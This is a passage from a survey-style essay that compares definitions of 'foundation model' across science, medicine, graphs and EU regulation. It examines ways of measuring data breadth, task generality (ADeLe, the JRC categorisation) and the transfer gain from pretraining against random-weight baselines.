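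Choi and colleagues report these results, measuring errors against a conventional simulation:

| Problem | Training | Test | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in a lattice | Two kinds of element, a joint and a strut | A whole lattice | Under 1% |
| Steady flow through a porous material | 2,000 random blocks of 2 × 2 elements | Up to 16 × 16 elements | Under 4% |
| Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow | 2,000 simulations of 2 × 2 elements | 10 × 10 elements | 1% |
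| Poisson equation, which describes steady states such as the temperature of a heated plate | Wave-shaped sources | A spiral source on 32 × 32 elements | About 0.7% |
| Poisson and Burgers equations in one network | 4,000 Poisson and 101,000 Burgers snapshots | New conditions for each equation | About 6% and 1% |

#### Whether DD-FEM meets the definition

The results are strongest on reuse without retraining. The porous-material elements, trained on blocks of four, worked in an assembly of 256 with 64 times the area. The lattice simulation ran more than 1,000 times faster than a conventional one.

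The evidence of breadth is much weaker. The first four rows of the table describe four separately trained sets of functions, each for one kind of problem. They show that the same method works for several problems, but the definition requires one trained model to handle several. Only the last row comes close, because its network was trained on both equations before the test. That result shows that one network can represent two kinds of solution, but not that it could help with a third equation. Choi and colleagues do not report the error of a network trained on the same Poisson data alone, so it is unclear whether training on both equations helped or hurt. They suggest that more Poisson samples could improve the result.

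Two equations are also few for a "broad distribution" of physical systems. Choi and colleagues assess one work that used a single network for three equations (Poisson, advection–diffusion and Helmholtz), and they object that its generalisation is limited because all three belong to the same mathematical class. The two equations in DD-FEM's shared network come from different classes, but the reported errors are all for simulating a system from known conditions. The definition's examples of diverse tasks also include working out unknown causes from measurements and controlling a system.

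Choi and colleagues stress that DD-FEM is a framework, not a specific method. They exclude the ordinary finite element method because it does not learn from data, but the same reason would exclude DD-FEM until someone trains its elements. A particular library of trained elements that works across many areas of physics could meet their definition, and they hope that researchers will build one together. They describe DD-FEM as "a step toward" foundation models, which is a fair description of their evidence.

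### Requiring evidence of reuse

A 2026 proposal for a neighbouring field puts less weight on how widely a model generalises and more on whether its pretraining contributes anything. Roy, Tripura and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems*, set six requirements, each with an experiment that could show a model failing it:

- One pretrained core does a substantial part of the work on every task, though each task may have its own small input and output parts.
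- The core learned from physical systems that differ in structure.
- The model accepts different kinds of input, such as scattered sensor readings or the history of the load on a metal part.
- It produces results on different shapes and coordinate systems without forcing them all onto one grid.
- Adding a task changes only a small part of the model and leaves its earlier predictions intact, and the pretrained core must help with the new task.
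- The developers compare it with specialised models and report any loss of accuracy.

Roy and colleagues trained their model, GEODE, on three tasks together: fluid flow in a cavity, radiation from cosmic rays around the globe, and stress in a deforming material. They then froze the core and trained new input and output parts, equal to 2.1% of the model's weights, for a heat exchanger. The median error on the new task was 0.719%, and the earlier predictions did not change. When they instead fine-tuned every weight, errors on the earlier tasks grew by factors of 14 to 29.

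Those results alone do not show that the pretrained core was reused, because a collection of entirely separate models would also keep its old predictions when someone added another. Roy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a core of the same design, filled with random numbers of matching overall size. The pretrained core helped most when the new task had little data. With enough data, it did no better than the random core, so the newly trained parts must have learned the task themselves.

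GEODE may not meet Choi and colleagues' definition, because it gets a new input encoder and other components for every task, which they might count as structural modification. Roy and colleagues allow these changes because a sensor reading and a loading history have no common format. DD-FEM has not been shown to meet Roy and colleagues' definition, because there is no reported comparison with random functions in place of the learned ones.

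Both groups also wrote the criteria on which their own system then did best. Roy and colleagues are careful not to propose their requirements as a universal definition, and they give GEODE only partial credit on the last one because specialised models were more accurate on three of the five tasks. They also found that a scorecard can easily mislead. One competing model's error on cavity flow fell from 59.21% to 2.195% when they corrected the scaling of its input coordinates, without any change to its weights.

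### Three verdicts on one model of atoms

Interatomic potentials estimate the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Chemists and materials scientists use this energy to calculate the forces on the atoms and simulate how they move. MACE-MP-0 is a neural-network potential trained on more than 150,000 inorganic crystal structures. Its developers call it a foundation model, and Choi and colleagues say it meets many of the core criteria because people have used it for solids, liquids, gases and catalysts without retraining.

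Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials*, calling MACE-MP-0 an excellent "universal" potential but not a foundation model. Their first criterion is that performance improves predictably with more weights, data and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. They also expect a fine-tuned foundation model to beat models trained from scratch on a broad range of downstream tasks. In their view, MACE-MP-0 had not shown this. It had learned from labelled examples to predict only the energies and forces calculated by one approximate quantum method.

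The disagreement is mostly about how to count tasks. Choi and colleagues count different applications as separate tasks, while Yuan and colleagues count them as one because the network outputs energies and forces whether the simulation is of a liquid or a catalyst. The Stanford definition does not specify which method to use.

Choi and colleagues' verdict also has a factual problem, because MACE-MP-0 does have a symmetry of physics built into its network. They write that it does not build in symmetries, but *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes the MACE design as equivariant, which means that rotating the whole group of atoms rotates the predicted forces in the same way.

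Creed and colleagues take a different approach to the definition. They start from the Stanford report's five properties of network designs and reinterpret each for models of atoms:

- Expressivity becomes the range of physical interactions that a model can capture.
- Scalability remains improvement with more data, weights and computing power, together with practical speed.
- Memory becomes the ability to learn about a new kind of material without forgetting the old ones.
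- Multimodality becomes learning from calculations of differing accuracy.
- Compositionality becomes describing a large system, such as a polymer, after seeing only the surroundings of atoms in its smaller units.

Creed and colleagues find that current models have different subsets of these properties, and leave open whether every such model needs all of them. Some of the reinterpretations change the original idea considerably. For example, they acknowledge that two sets of quantum calculations are not strictly different modalities. They also use the five properties to identify foundation models, so a model of atoms could fail to qualify because it lacks a property that BERT and GPT-3 were never required to have.

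### Looser definitions in physics, medicine and the study of science

*Foundation models for high-energy physics* gives a more lenient definition for particle physics, which includes any model that meets three conditions. Its developers pretrained it on a large amount of data with the explicit aim of creating an internal representation useful for other tasks. They then fine-tuned it for a different task, or for the same task on a different dataset. It performed better than it would have without the pretrained representation.

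A single further dataset is therefore enough. The review includes L-GATr, which its developers pretrained to classify jets (the sprays of particles that collisions produce) and then fine-tuned to do the same on other datasets. They do not claim that it is a foundation model. The review does not require self-supervision, which is reasonable because physicists have high-quality simulations in which every particle is already labeled. In most other fields, people would have to add such labels by hand.

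*From PhysioNet to foundation models*, an article about recordings of the heart's electrical activity, supports the same choice. It quotes an IBM definition that requires "unlabeled" data and objects that the word's meaning is unclear. It also points out that a model trained for one specific task can generalise to many others if its data cover enough physiological variation. If so, requiring unlabeled data would exclude some models that do what people want from a foundation model.

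The review *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* takes nearly the opposite approach. It lists self-supervised or unsupervised training as a criterion, but its requirement for breadth is specific and easy to meet. The training data must include at least two imaging methods, such as MRI and CT, at least two organs including the brain, or at least two brain diseases. A model that diagnoses only brain tumours therefore has sufficiently diverse data if it was trained on both MRI and CT scans.

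Anyone who knows what is in the training data can check whether a model meets this rule, but not whether the data is "broad". The review does not consistently apply its other criterion, that training be self-supervised or unsupervised. One of its examples is a model trained to outline both tumours and multiple sclerosis lesions, and such training normally uses scans on which experts have already drawn the outlines. That model would fail the criterion because it learned from human labels.

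In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define foundation models as tools because they wanted to measure how many scientists use them. The distinguishing feature in their definition is cost. A foundation model is a pretrained model that requires substantial investment in data, computing power and expertise, but that people can then adapt and reuse efficiently across a wide range of tasks. The researchers selected 1,629 models released by 2024 from about 2,100 candidates.

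The definition strongly affects their findings. They estimate that the share of scientific publications that used or customised a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024, and that vision models accounted for 62% of all use. Their list includes AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, networks best known for classifying ImageNet photographs. Bommasani and colleagues treated ImageNet classifiers as forerunners of foundation models. Excluding these networks would lower the adoption figure and make the trend start later.

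Trišović and colleagues set no minimum for "substantial investment", and any fixed sum would soon be out of date. About two-fifths of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 100 million weights, and most of those smaller models would be cheap to train today. Cost explains why people share these models instead of each training their own, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular model is a foundation model, because the same network would stop qualifying if somebody found a cheaper way to train it.

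### Stating the scope of the claim

Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* that "graph foundation model" is not a well-defined term. A graph is a set of points with connections between them, and it can represent a social network, a road system or a molecule. Some models with that label work only on molecules, others only on roads, and others only predict missing connections. Molecular and road data have little in common except the graph format.

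The label is also a poor guide to quality. Platonov and colleagues tested nine such models on predicting properties of individual points in a graph, such as whether a user is a fraudster. Six of them always did worse than ordinary graph networks carefully tuned for each dataset. On one dataset of product categories, the six had accuracies of 9% to 20%, compared with 63% to 73% for the ordinary networks. The other three, which usually beat the ordinary networks, had been trained on large numbers of artificial datasets to learn a new task from labelled examples in the input.

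*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes that a general foundation model for graphs does not exist yet. Text models can break any document into tokens, but graphs from different fields have no common unit of this kind. The survey proposes a demanding test, in which a general model should do something useful with a graph from a field it has never encountered, with little or no training for that field. The well-established models that transfer from one set of molecules to another would not pass this test.

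Platonov and colleagues ask developers to state which graphs and tasks their model is for. McDermott and colleagues define the same idea mathematically. Their definition covers models that can attempt every task in a stated set without further training, and they exclude models such as BERT that people normally have to fine-tune. They note that the set could contain a single task. A spam filter would then qualify for the set {detect spam}. They accept this as technically true but useless, and conclude that anyone claiming to have a foundation model must say which set of tasks they mean.

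### The definitions compared

Whether a familiar model counts as a foundation model depends on the definition. BERT satisfies the Stanford definition but is outside the group that McDermott and colleagues study. An ImageNet classifier counts under Trišović and colleagues' definition, and can count under the physics definition if its makers meant it for reuse. The brain-imaging review's criteria exclude it because it was trained on human labels. A weather model that only forecasts would not meet Choi and colleagues' requirement to generalise across scientific problems, however accurate it was.

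In the table, "typical" means that a definition mentions self-supervision without requiring it. Marcus and Davis do not define "foundation model", so their row describes what they think a foundation for AI should be.

| Source | Training data | Self-supervision | Range of use | Required performance | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Broad | Typical | Many downstream tasks, after adaptation | None | Scale, in one of two wordings |
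| Marcus and Davis | Not specified | No | General intelligence | Reliable | Seven abilities, including common sense |
| Choi and colleagues | Many applications or physical systems | No | Many problems, shapes, tasks and conditions | Strong, with no threshold | No retraining from scratch or structural change |
| Roy and colleagues | Structurally different physical systems | No | Several kinds of input and output, and new tasks | Pretrained core beats a random one | Old predictions unchanged; comparison with specialised models |
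| Yuan and colleagues | Large and diverse | Typical | Many tasks, after fine-tuning | Better than training from scratch | Scaling laws |
| Creed and colleagues | Large and diverse | No | Many atomic simulations | No threshold | Five reinterpreted properties, as a working definition |
| *Foundation models for high-energy physics* | Large amount | No | One other task or dataset | Better than without pretraining | Makers intended it as a base |
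| *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* | Two imaging methods, organs or brain diseases | Required, or unsupervised | Specialised tasks, after fine-tuning | Shown to be effective | None |
| Trişović and colleagues | Substantial investment | No | Many downstream tasks | None | Costly to develop, efficient to adapt |
| McDermott and colleagues | Not specified | No | Every task in a stated set | None | No further training |
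| EU AI Act, on general-purpose AI models | Large amount, as an example | Typical | Many distinct tasks | Competent | Significant generality |

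## Broad data and many tasks: how breadth could be measured

The Stanford definition requires broad training data and a wide range of downstream tasks but sets no minimum for either. Anyone testing a model against it first has to decide what to count.

### What makes data broad

"Broad" could refer to the volume of the data, the number of sources, the variety of the content, or the absence of human labels. These properties often occur together. Text collected from all over the web, for example, is plentiful, comes from many sites, covers many subjects, and needs no annotation. But training data can have some of these properties without the others, as it does for HyenaDNA, TabPFN and Segment Anything, whose developers all describe their work as building foundation models.

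HyenaDNA was trained on one human reference genome, a sequence of about 3 billion letters. Because there are only four different letters, the sequence would fit into about 800 megabytes, compared with about 570 gigabytes of filtered web text for GPT-3. HyenaDNA's data are therefore narrow in volume and number of sources. Their variety is harder to judge, because they come from one species but include genes, the regions that switch genes on and off, and long repetitive stretches.

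More genomes would not necessarily have made the data much more varied. One version of the Nucleotide Transformer, an earlier and far larger model, was trained on 3,202 human genomes. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, so this training set had thousands of times the volume of a single genome but only slightly more variety. Nguyen and colleagues reported that HyenaDNA reached the best results to date on 12 of the 18 datasets used to test the Nucleotide Transformer. The two models also differ in design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

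TabPFN makes predictions from tables, such as patient records or loan applications. The original version trained on millions of artificial tables and learned to predict one column from the others. A single program made these tables by inventing random relationships between columns and generating a table from each. The tables contain no facts about the world and vary only in the patterns that connect their columns. A user can give TabPFN a real table in which only some rows have answers, and it predicts the rest without any change to its weights. The training is supervised because every artificial table includes the right answers, but no person had to label anything.

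Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outlines an object in a picture when the user clicks on it or draws a box around it. Its training set contains 11 million photographs and about 1.1 billion outlines, called masks. Annotators helped make the first ten million or so masks, and the model then generated more than 99% of the published masks automatically. The masks are not labeled with object names and cover almost anything with a visible edge.

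| Model | Volume | Sources | Variety | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | About 3 billion letters | One reference genome | One species, many kinds of DNA region | None |
| TabPFN | Millions of tables | One program | Many patterns, no real subject matter | Generated by the program |
| Segment Anything | 11 million photographs | A large photo collection | Many kinds of object | Masks, first partly by hand, then automatic |

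Variety is a better measure of breadth than volume, number of sources or the absence of labels, and it is what people usually seem to mean by "broad". Near-identical copies increase volume and the number of sources without adding variety. The absence of labels makes broad data easier to collect, but using it as the measure would rank HyenaDNA's single unlabelled genome as broader than Segment Anything's labelled photographs.

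Ecologists have a simple way to measure variety that would also work for training data. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the shares of n categories, the effective number of categories is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

N is 4 for four equal categories, but barely above 1 if one of the four makes up 97% of the data. GPT-3's training mix was roughly 60% general web pages, 22% web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 8% each from two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia, which gives N ≈ 2.4. Counting the general web pages as 1,000 sites of equal size, instead of as one category, raises N to about 16, although the data are the same. The measure is useful for comparing two datasets divided in the same way, but it cannot show that a dataset is broad until people agree on the categories.

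### The problem of counting tasks

The number of tasks depends just as heavily on how finely someone divides them. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined this problem for general-purpose AI systems, a category that overlaps with foundation models, in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, written while the EU was drafting its AI Act. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems met the draft definition of general-purpose AI, and another 13% were not sure.

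Uuk and colleagues compare four approaches, based on how many distinct tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how well it adapts to new ones, and whether abilities emerge as systems grow. They want a practical test that works for all kinds of AI and remains usable as the technology changes.

Counting the tasks a system can do requires a list of tasks. The policy researcher Nicolas Moës had suggested that a system should qualify if it could foreseeably carry out a broad range of tasks, such as ten or more, from an official EU list. No such list existed, so Uuk and colleagues looked for substitutes. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements and 300 broader "intermediate work activities". BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, such as identifying the legal moves in a chess position.

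Suppose a model can do everything in one of the 300 activities and nothing else. If every task statement belonged to exactly one activity, the average activity would contain 19,500 / 300 = 65 statements. The model would then score 1 on the list of activities and 65 on the list of statements, so a threshold of ten tasks would classify it as narrow on the first list and general on the second. If the activity is operating machinery, the model will probably score 0 on BIG-bench.

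Using a share of the list solves the problem only if the finer list divides every activity equally finely. In that case, the model's shares are 1/300 and 65/19,500, both about 0.33%. But if the model's activity contained 195 statements, its share of the finer list would be 1%, and a threshold of 0.5% would again class the model as narrow on one list and general on the other. Real lists are uneven in this way. Uuk and colleagues point out that O\*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as different tasks.

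The kinds of tasks on the list also matter. A language model could pass all 213 BIG-bench tasks and still be unable to outline an object in a photograph, while Segment Anything, which can outline objects, would fail all of them. Uuk and colleagues add that someone would have to keep updating any official list, and that a developer might limit a product to nine tasks to stay below a threshold of ten.

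A count also doesn't show how a system came to do its tasks. A voice assistant made of fifty separate programs can do fifty tasks, but it is no more able to take on a fifty-first than any one of those programs. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes generality that comes from bundling from a system's ability to do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between closed-world systems, whose tasks are fixed in advance, and open-world systems, which also face tasks that arise later, often with little data. Adaptability to later tasks is central to the Stanford definition, so a long list of tasks that developers trained a model for is weak evidence that it meets the definition.

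### Performance, adaptability and emergence

Uuk and colleagues' performance approach deals with systems that can attempt many tasks but do them badly. For example, a rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report. The approach is flexible because benchmarks exist for many kinds of task. But someone has to choose the benchmarks and set a pass mark for each, and some benchmarks are misleading. A developer who wants to avoid regulation may also misrepresent what a system can do.

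Adaptability is the measure closest to the Stanford definition. Uuk and colleagues contrast a face-recognition system, which works only on images and is limited in what else it can recognise, with AI Dungeon, a game whose developers had customised GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities. The approach also works for images, video and robots. Its weakness, according to Uuk and colleagues, is that some systems without a fixed purpose cannot learn new tasks from a few examples, or can do so only for certain types of task.

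An adaptability test also needs a limit on the resources for adaptation. With a million labelled examples and enough computing power, an engineer could retrain almost any large network for almost any task. A tester could allow, say, 100 examples and one hour on a single processor, then count the tasks the model does acceptably. The count alone would not show whether the model's success came from pretraining.

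Uuk and colleagues themselves say that emergence is a poor way to rule systems out. Nobody can reliably predict which systems will develop unexpected abilities, and a system that has shown none may still be general.

They propose that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, although they also say that the approaches work best together. If passing one threshold is enough, the autocomplete program could qualify on quantity alone, which is the problem the performance test was meant to solve. Requiring a system to do many tasks and do them well would exclude the program.

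### Separating capability from generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) sort tasks by difficulty rather than by kind. Their principle is that a fully general agent can do every task up to a certain difficulty, whatever the task is about.

Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent completes. Its capability is the area under this curve:

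Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean step, in which the agent does everything up to some point and nothing beyond it:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S. Take three agents and tasks whose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 4:

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every task up to difficulty 2 and none above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
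| Does half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Does only the tasks above difficulty 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

All three agents complete half of the tasks, so an average score would not distinguish them. The agent in the middle row might answer every chemistry question and no history question. The formula detects this unevenness even if no one has labelled the questions by subject.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on a test of continuing series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were among the most capable but were less general than most of the people. The programs solved some difficult series that followed that kind of pattern and failed easy ones that followed another.

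But this generality measures only how even performance is within the set of tasks the tester chose. On a version of the measure rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the average was 0.75 for 419 programs that classify iris flowers into three species and 0.31 for 496 people who solved mazes. The programs succeed consistently on easy flowers, but they can only classify irises, so their higher average does not make them broader than people.

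The result also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured a flower's difficulty by whether its closest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured it by the number of yes-or-no conditions needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier. The formula can show whether a model covers a range of tasks evenly, but the tester has to make sure that the range is wide.

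### Annotated demand levels

Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) is an attempt to supply that range. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each test question on 18 demands, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes.

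For example, a question in a classic psychology test is where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This question may be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Rating each ability separately lets one question count towards several abilities, and avoids having to decide whether "recommending" and "advising" are separate tasks.

The procedure has four steps:

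1. A language model rates every question on the 18 scales, following written rules. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people on a sample.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the tester sets aside every question that demands more on some other scale, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause.
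4. The tester plots the model's success rate against the level of demand and fits a smooth falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Step 3 left about 3,800 questions for knowledge of the natural sciences. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was measured at 4.3. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

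The profile also helps to explain why a model can score very differently on benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1 respectively. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

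An ADeLe profile is still a list of 18 numbers. Deciding whether a model is general requires a way to combine them.

### Four domains and one score

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published such a method in 2025. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, wanted to make the AI Act's phrase "significant generality" measurable. They started from 14 cognitive abilities, based partly on a theory of human intelligence, and chose four domains as most relevant:

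- Attention and search: focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet certain criteria.
- Comprehension and compositional expression: understanding and expressing ideas.
- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning.

The tester first excludes any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks, then uses ADeLe to measure the ability aᵢ in each domain. Burden and colleagues offer three averages for combining n abilities:

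- Arithmetic mean: (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean: n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

One option is to count a model as general-purpose if its average score reaches a threshold. Another is to apply the threshold to each domain and require a minimum number of passes, such as three out of four.

Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1 on four abilities, and the threshold is 4. It passes by the arithmetic mean (4.0) and under the three-out-of-four rule, but fails by the geometric mean (about 3.3) and the harmonic mean (2.5). The choice of formula therefore determines whether one serious weakness disqualifies a model.

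For the 15 language models that Burden and colleagues assessed, the choice made little difference:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

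The different averages give similar scores because each model's abilities are fairly even across the domains. Burden and colleagues take this as a reason to use the arithmetic mean, which is the simplest. This evenness also means that the score does little to separate generality from capability in these models. GPT-3.5-Turbo is about as balanced as GPT-4o but scores lower because it is weaker overall, so a threshold excludes it for low capability.

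The threshold matters much more than the formula. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to regulators but suggest that 4.0 would capture the models people intuitively consider general-purpose. They name GPT-4o as an example, but it scores 3.90 in their own table and would miss that threshold, while the much smaller DeepSeek model would pass.

This measure differs greatly from the Stanford definition, as the result for davinci-002 shows. OpenAI offered davinci-002 as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base model. Like GPT-3, it was trained on broad text and developers could fine-tune it for many tasks, but it would fail at any threshold that Burden and colleagues consider. This is probably partly because base models are bad at following instructions. The framework measures only what a model can already do, while the Stanford definition also counts what it could do after further training.

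The counting problem also applies to the choice of domains. Burden and colleagues observe that what counts as a task and how many tasks make a "wide range" have to be decided together. Zhou and colleagues found that questions requiring a lot of conceptualisation and abstraction usually required a lot of logical reasoning too, so two of the four domains overlap considerably in their question set.

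A rival formula gives very different results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores each domain as 0, 0.5 or 1 and computes

G = 0.5 × (mean of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

where the sensorimotor score covers perceiving and acting physically. A language model with full marks in every cognitive domain and no body gets 0.5. So does a robot controller that moves perfectly and cannot reason at all. Burden and colleagues leave out sensorimotor ability because many demanding intellectual tasks do not need it. Both choices are defensible, but they reflect different ideas of what a general system is for.

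Verbal scales have the same difficulty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places agents on levels of generality, one of which requires success in the majority of human cognitive task domains. Checking whether an agent has reached that level requires deciding how many domains there are.

### Protein and weather models

A weather model can only forecast the weather, so Burden and colleagues' framework excludes it before any testing begins. The framework would exclude most models that predict a protein's structure from its sequence for the same reason.

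TabPFN is a less obvious case. Burden and colleagues accept a few worked examples as a form of instruction, and they list tables among the kinds of data a model may handle. TabPFN learns each new prediction task from the completed rows in its input, which is close to their description of learning and abstraction, but it cannot write sentences. If it scored 5 for learning and abstraction, 3 for quantitative reasoning and 0 in the other two domains, its arithmetic mean would be 2, below GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

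It is unclear whether the same scales would work for such models with new questions. This would rely on an assumption stated in an *ADELE technical blog*, that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities shared by humans, animals and machines. Even if that is true, predicting tomorrow's air pressure from millions of measurements may not be a cognitive task in this sense. Zhou and colleagues describe their present scales as relevant to tasks expressed in natural language.

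The units are also hard to apply to proteins. Burden and colleagues propose to anchor the scales in human performance, so that one person in 10 can do a task at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3, and so on. They admit that this is impractical at the top, since confirming level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, and they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. For proteins there may be no easier questions. Hardly anyone can work out a protein's shape from a sequence of 300 amino acids, so nearly every protein would be above the top of the scale, including those whose shapes models can easily predict.

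Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' formulas avoid this limitation because they need only a measure of difficulty that suits the task. For rats that had to remember smells, difficulty was the number of smells. For weather models, it could be the number of days ahead. Suppose one model forecasts both temperature and rain acceptably up to five days ahead, while another forecasts temperature acceptably up to ten days ahead but cannot forecast rain acceptably at all. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has a spread of 0 and the second a spread of 5. The lower spread identifies the more even forecaster, provided the tester has good reasons for choosing those two quantities and weighting them equally.

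Researchers can also derive the dimensions statistically. A report in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses principal components analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that account for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. Researchers could do the same with protein benchmarks, without any theory of human intelligence. Zhou and colleagues object that the results of such methods change whenever new models are added. The method also requires models that have been tested on the same benchmarks, and a protein model and a weather model have none in common. A biologist could therefore use it to compare the breadth of two protein models, but not to compare either with a weather model.

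## Generalisation: whether pretraining helps on new tasks and data

Engineers can fine-tune almost any network, so "can be adapted to many tasks" is a trivial condition unless someone compares the result with that of a network without pretraining.

This applies even to language models. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) skipped pretraining and gave networks with random weights only the heavy fine-tuning that normally follows it. A network with 7 billion weights trained this way solved 42.9% of a set of programming problems, compared with 56.0% for the same network with full pretraining. The network was therefore adaptable without pretraining, which added another 13 points.

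### Three meanings of generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" for success on new examples, on new tasks and under distribution shift, and each needs its own test. Suppose a weather model is trained on forty years of observations. Accurate forecasts for days that its developers held back from training would show that it generalises to new examples. Researchers could test it on a new task by adapting it to predict floods. They could test it under distribution shift by keeping the same task but changing the conditions, for example to a climate warmer than any in the training data, or to familiar conditions in new combinations.

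A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. The Stanford definition is about new tasks, so good forecasts for held-back days are no evidence that a weather model meets it. A spam filter that correctly sorts tomorrow's email is also handling new data without performing a new task.

### Transfer gain and the choice of comparison

Transfer gain measures what pretraining adds. For a given task, it is

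G = s_pre − s_ref

where s_pre is the pretrained model's score after adaptation and s_ref is the score of a comparison model that had the same labelled data but no pretraining. If the score is an error, the subtraction goes the other way round, so that a positive gain still means that pretraining helped.

Equal gains can mean different things on different tasks. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, therefore divides the gain by how far the pretrained model is above chance:

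gain = (s_pre − s_rand) / (s_pre − s_chance)

Here s_rand is the score of the same network starting from random weights. If pretraining raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets 50%, the result is 10/40, or 25%. If it raises accuracy from 10% to 20% on a task with 100 equally common categories, the result is 10/19, or 53%. The researchers restricted their main analysis to benchmarks on which pretraining helped, because easy tasks can hide its value. That restriction makes sense for studying how pretraining works, but it would exaggerate how often pretraining helps.

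A test can compare the pretrained model with the same network without pretraining, which isolates the effect of the pretrained weights. It can also use the best supervised baseline, meaning the best model of any design that learned only from the task's own labelled data. This second comparison is more useful to someone deciding which model to use.

In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) froze the weights of seven pretrained models for time series (measurements recorded at successive moments) and trained simple classifiers on their outputs. They then did the same with five randomly initialised versions of each network. Pretraining raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 68.9%, helping in 127 of 183 comparisons and hurting in 53. But on the 24 datasets that every method could handle, the best pretrained model averaged 73.1%,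 while three methods designed for classifying time series averaged about 75%. One of the three, ROCKET, uses random filters and no pretraining.

Pretraining therefore had a positive effect, but the method with the best average accuracy did not use it. This second comparison somewhat disadvantaged the pretrained models, because each one's score was an average over four classifiers, including those that suited it badly.

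Results also depend on whether the network's weights can change during adaptation. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, with their weights frozen. Random weights equalled or beat pretrained ones for three of six models on classifying sleep stages. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with the same networks trained from scratch on the task, and found that pretraining improved the final results. The gains became larger and more consistent with more labelled data. Both findings could be right if pretrained weights are a good starting point for training but not much better than random ones when frozen. The frozen comparison is also noisy, since two random versions of one network scored 0.857 and 0.741 on the same task.

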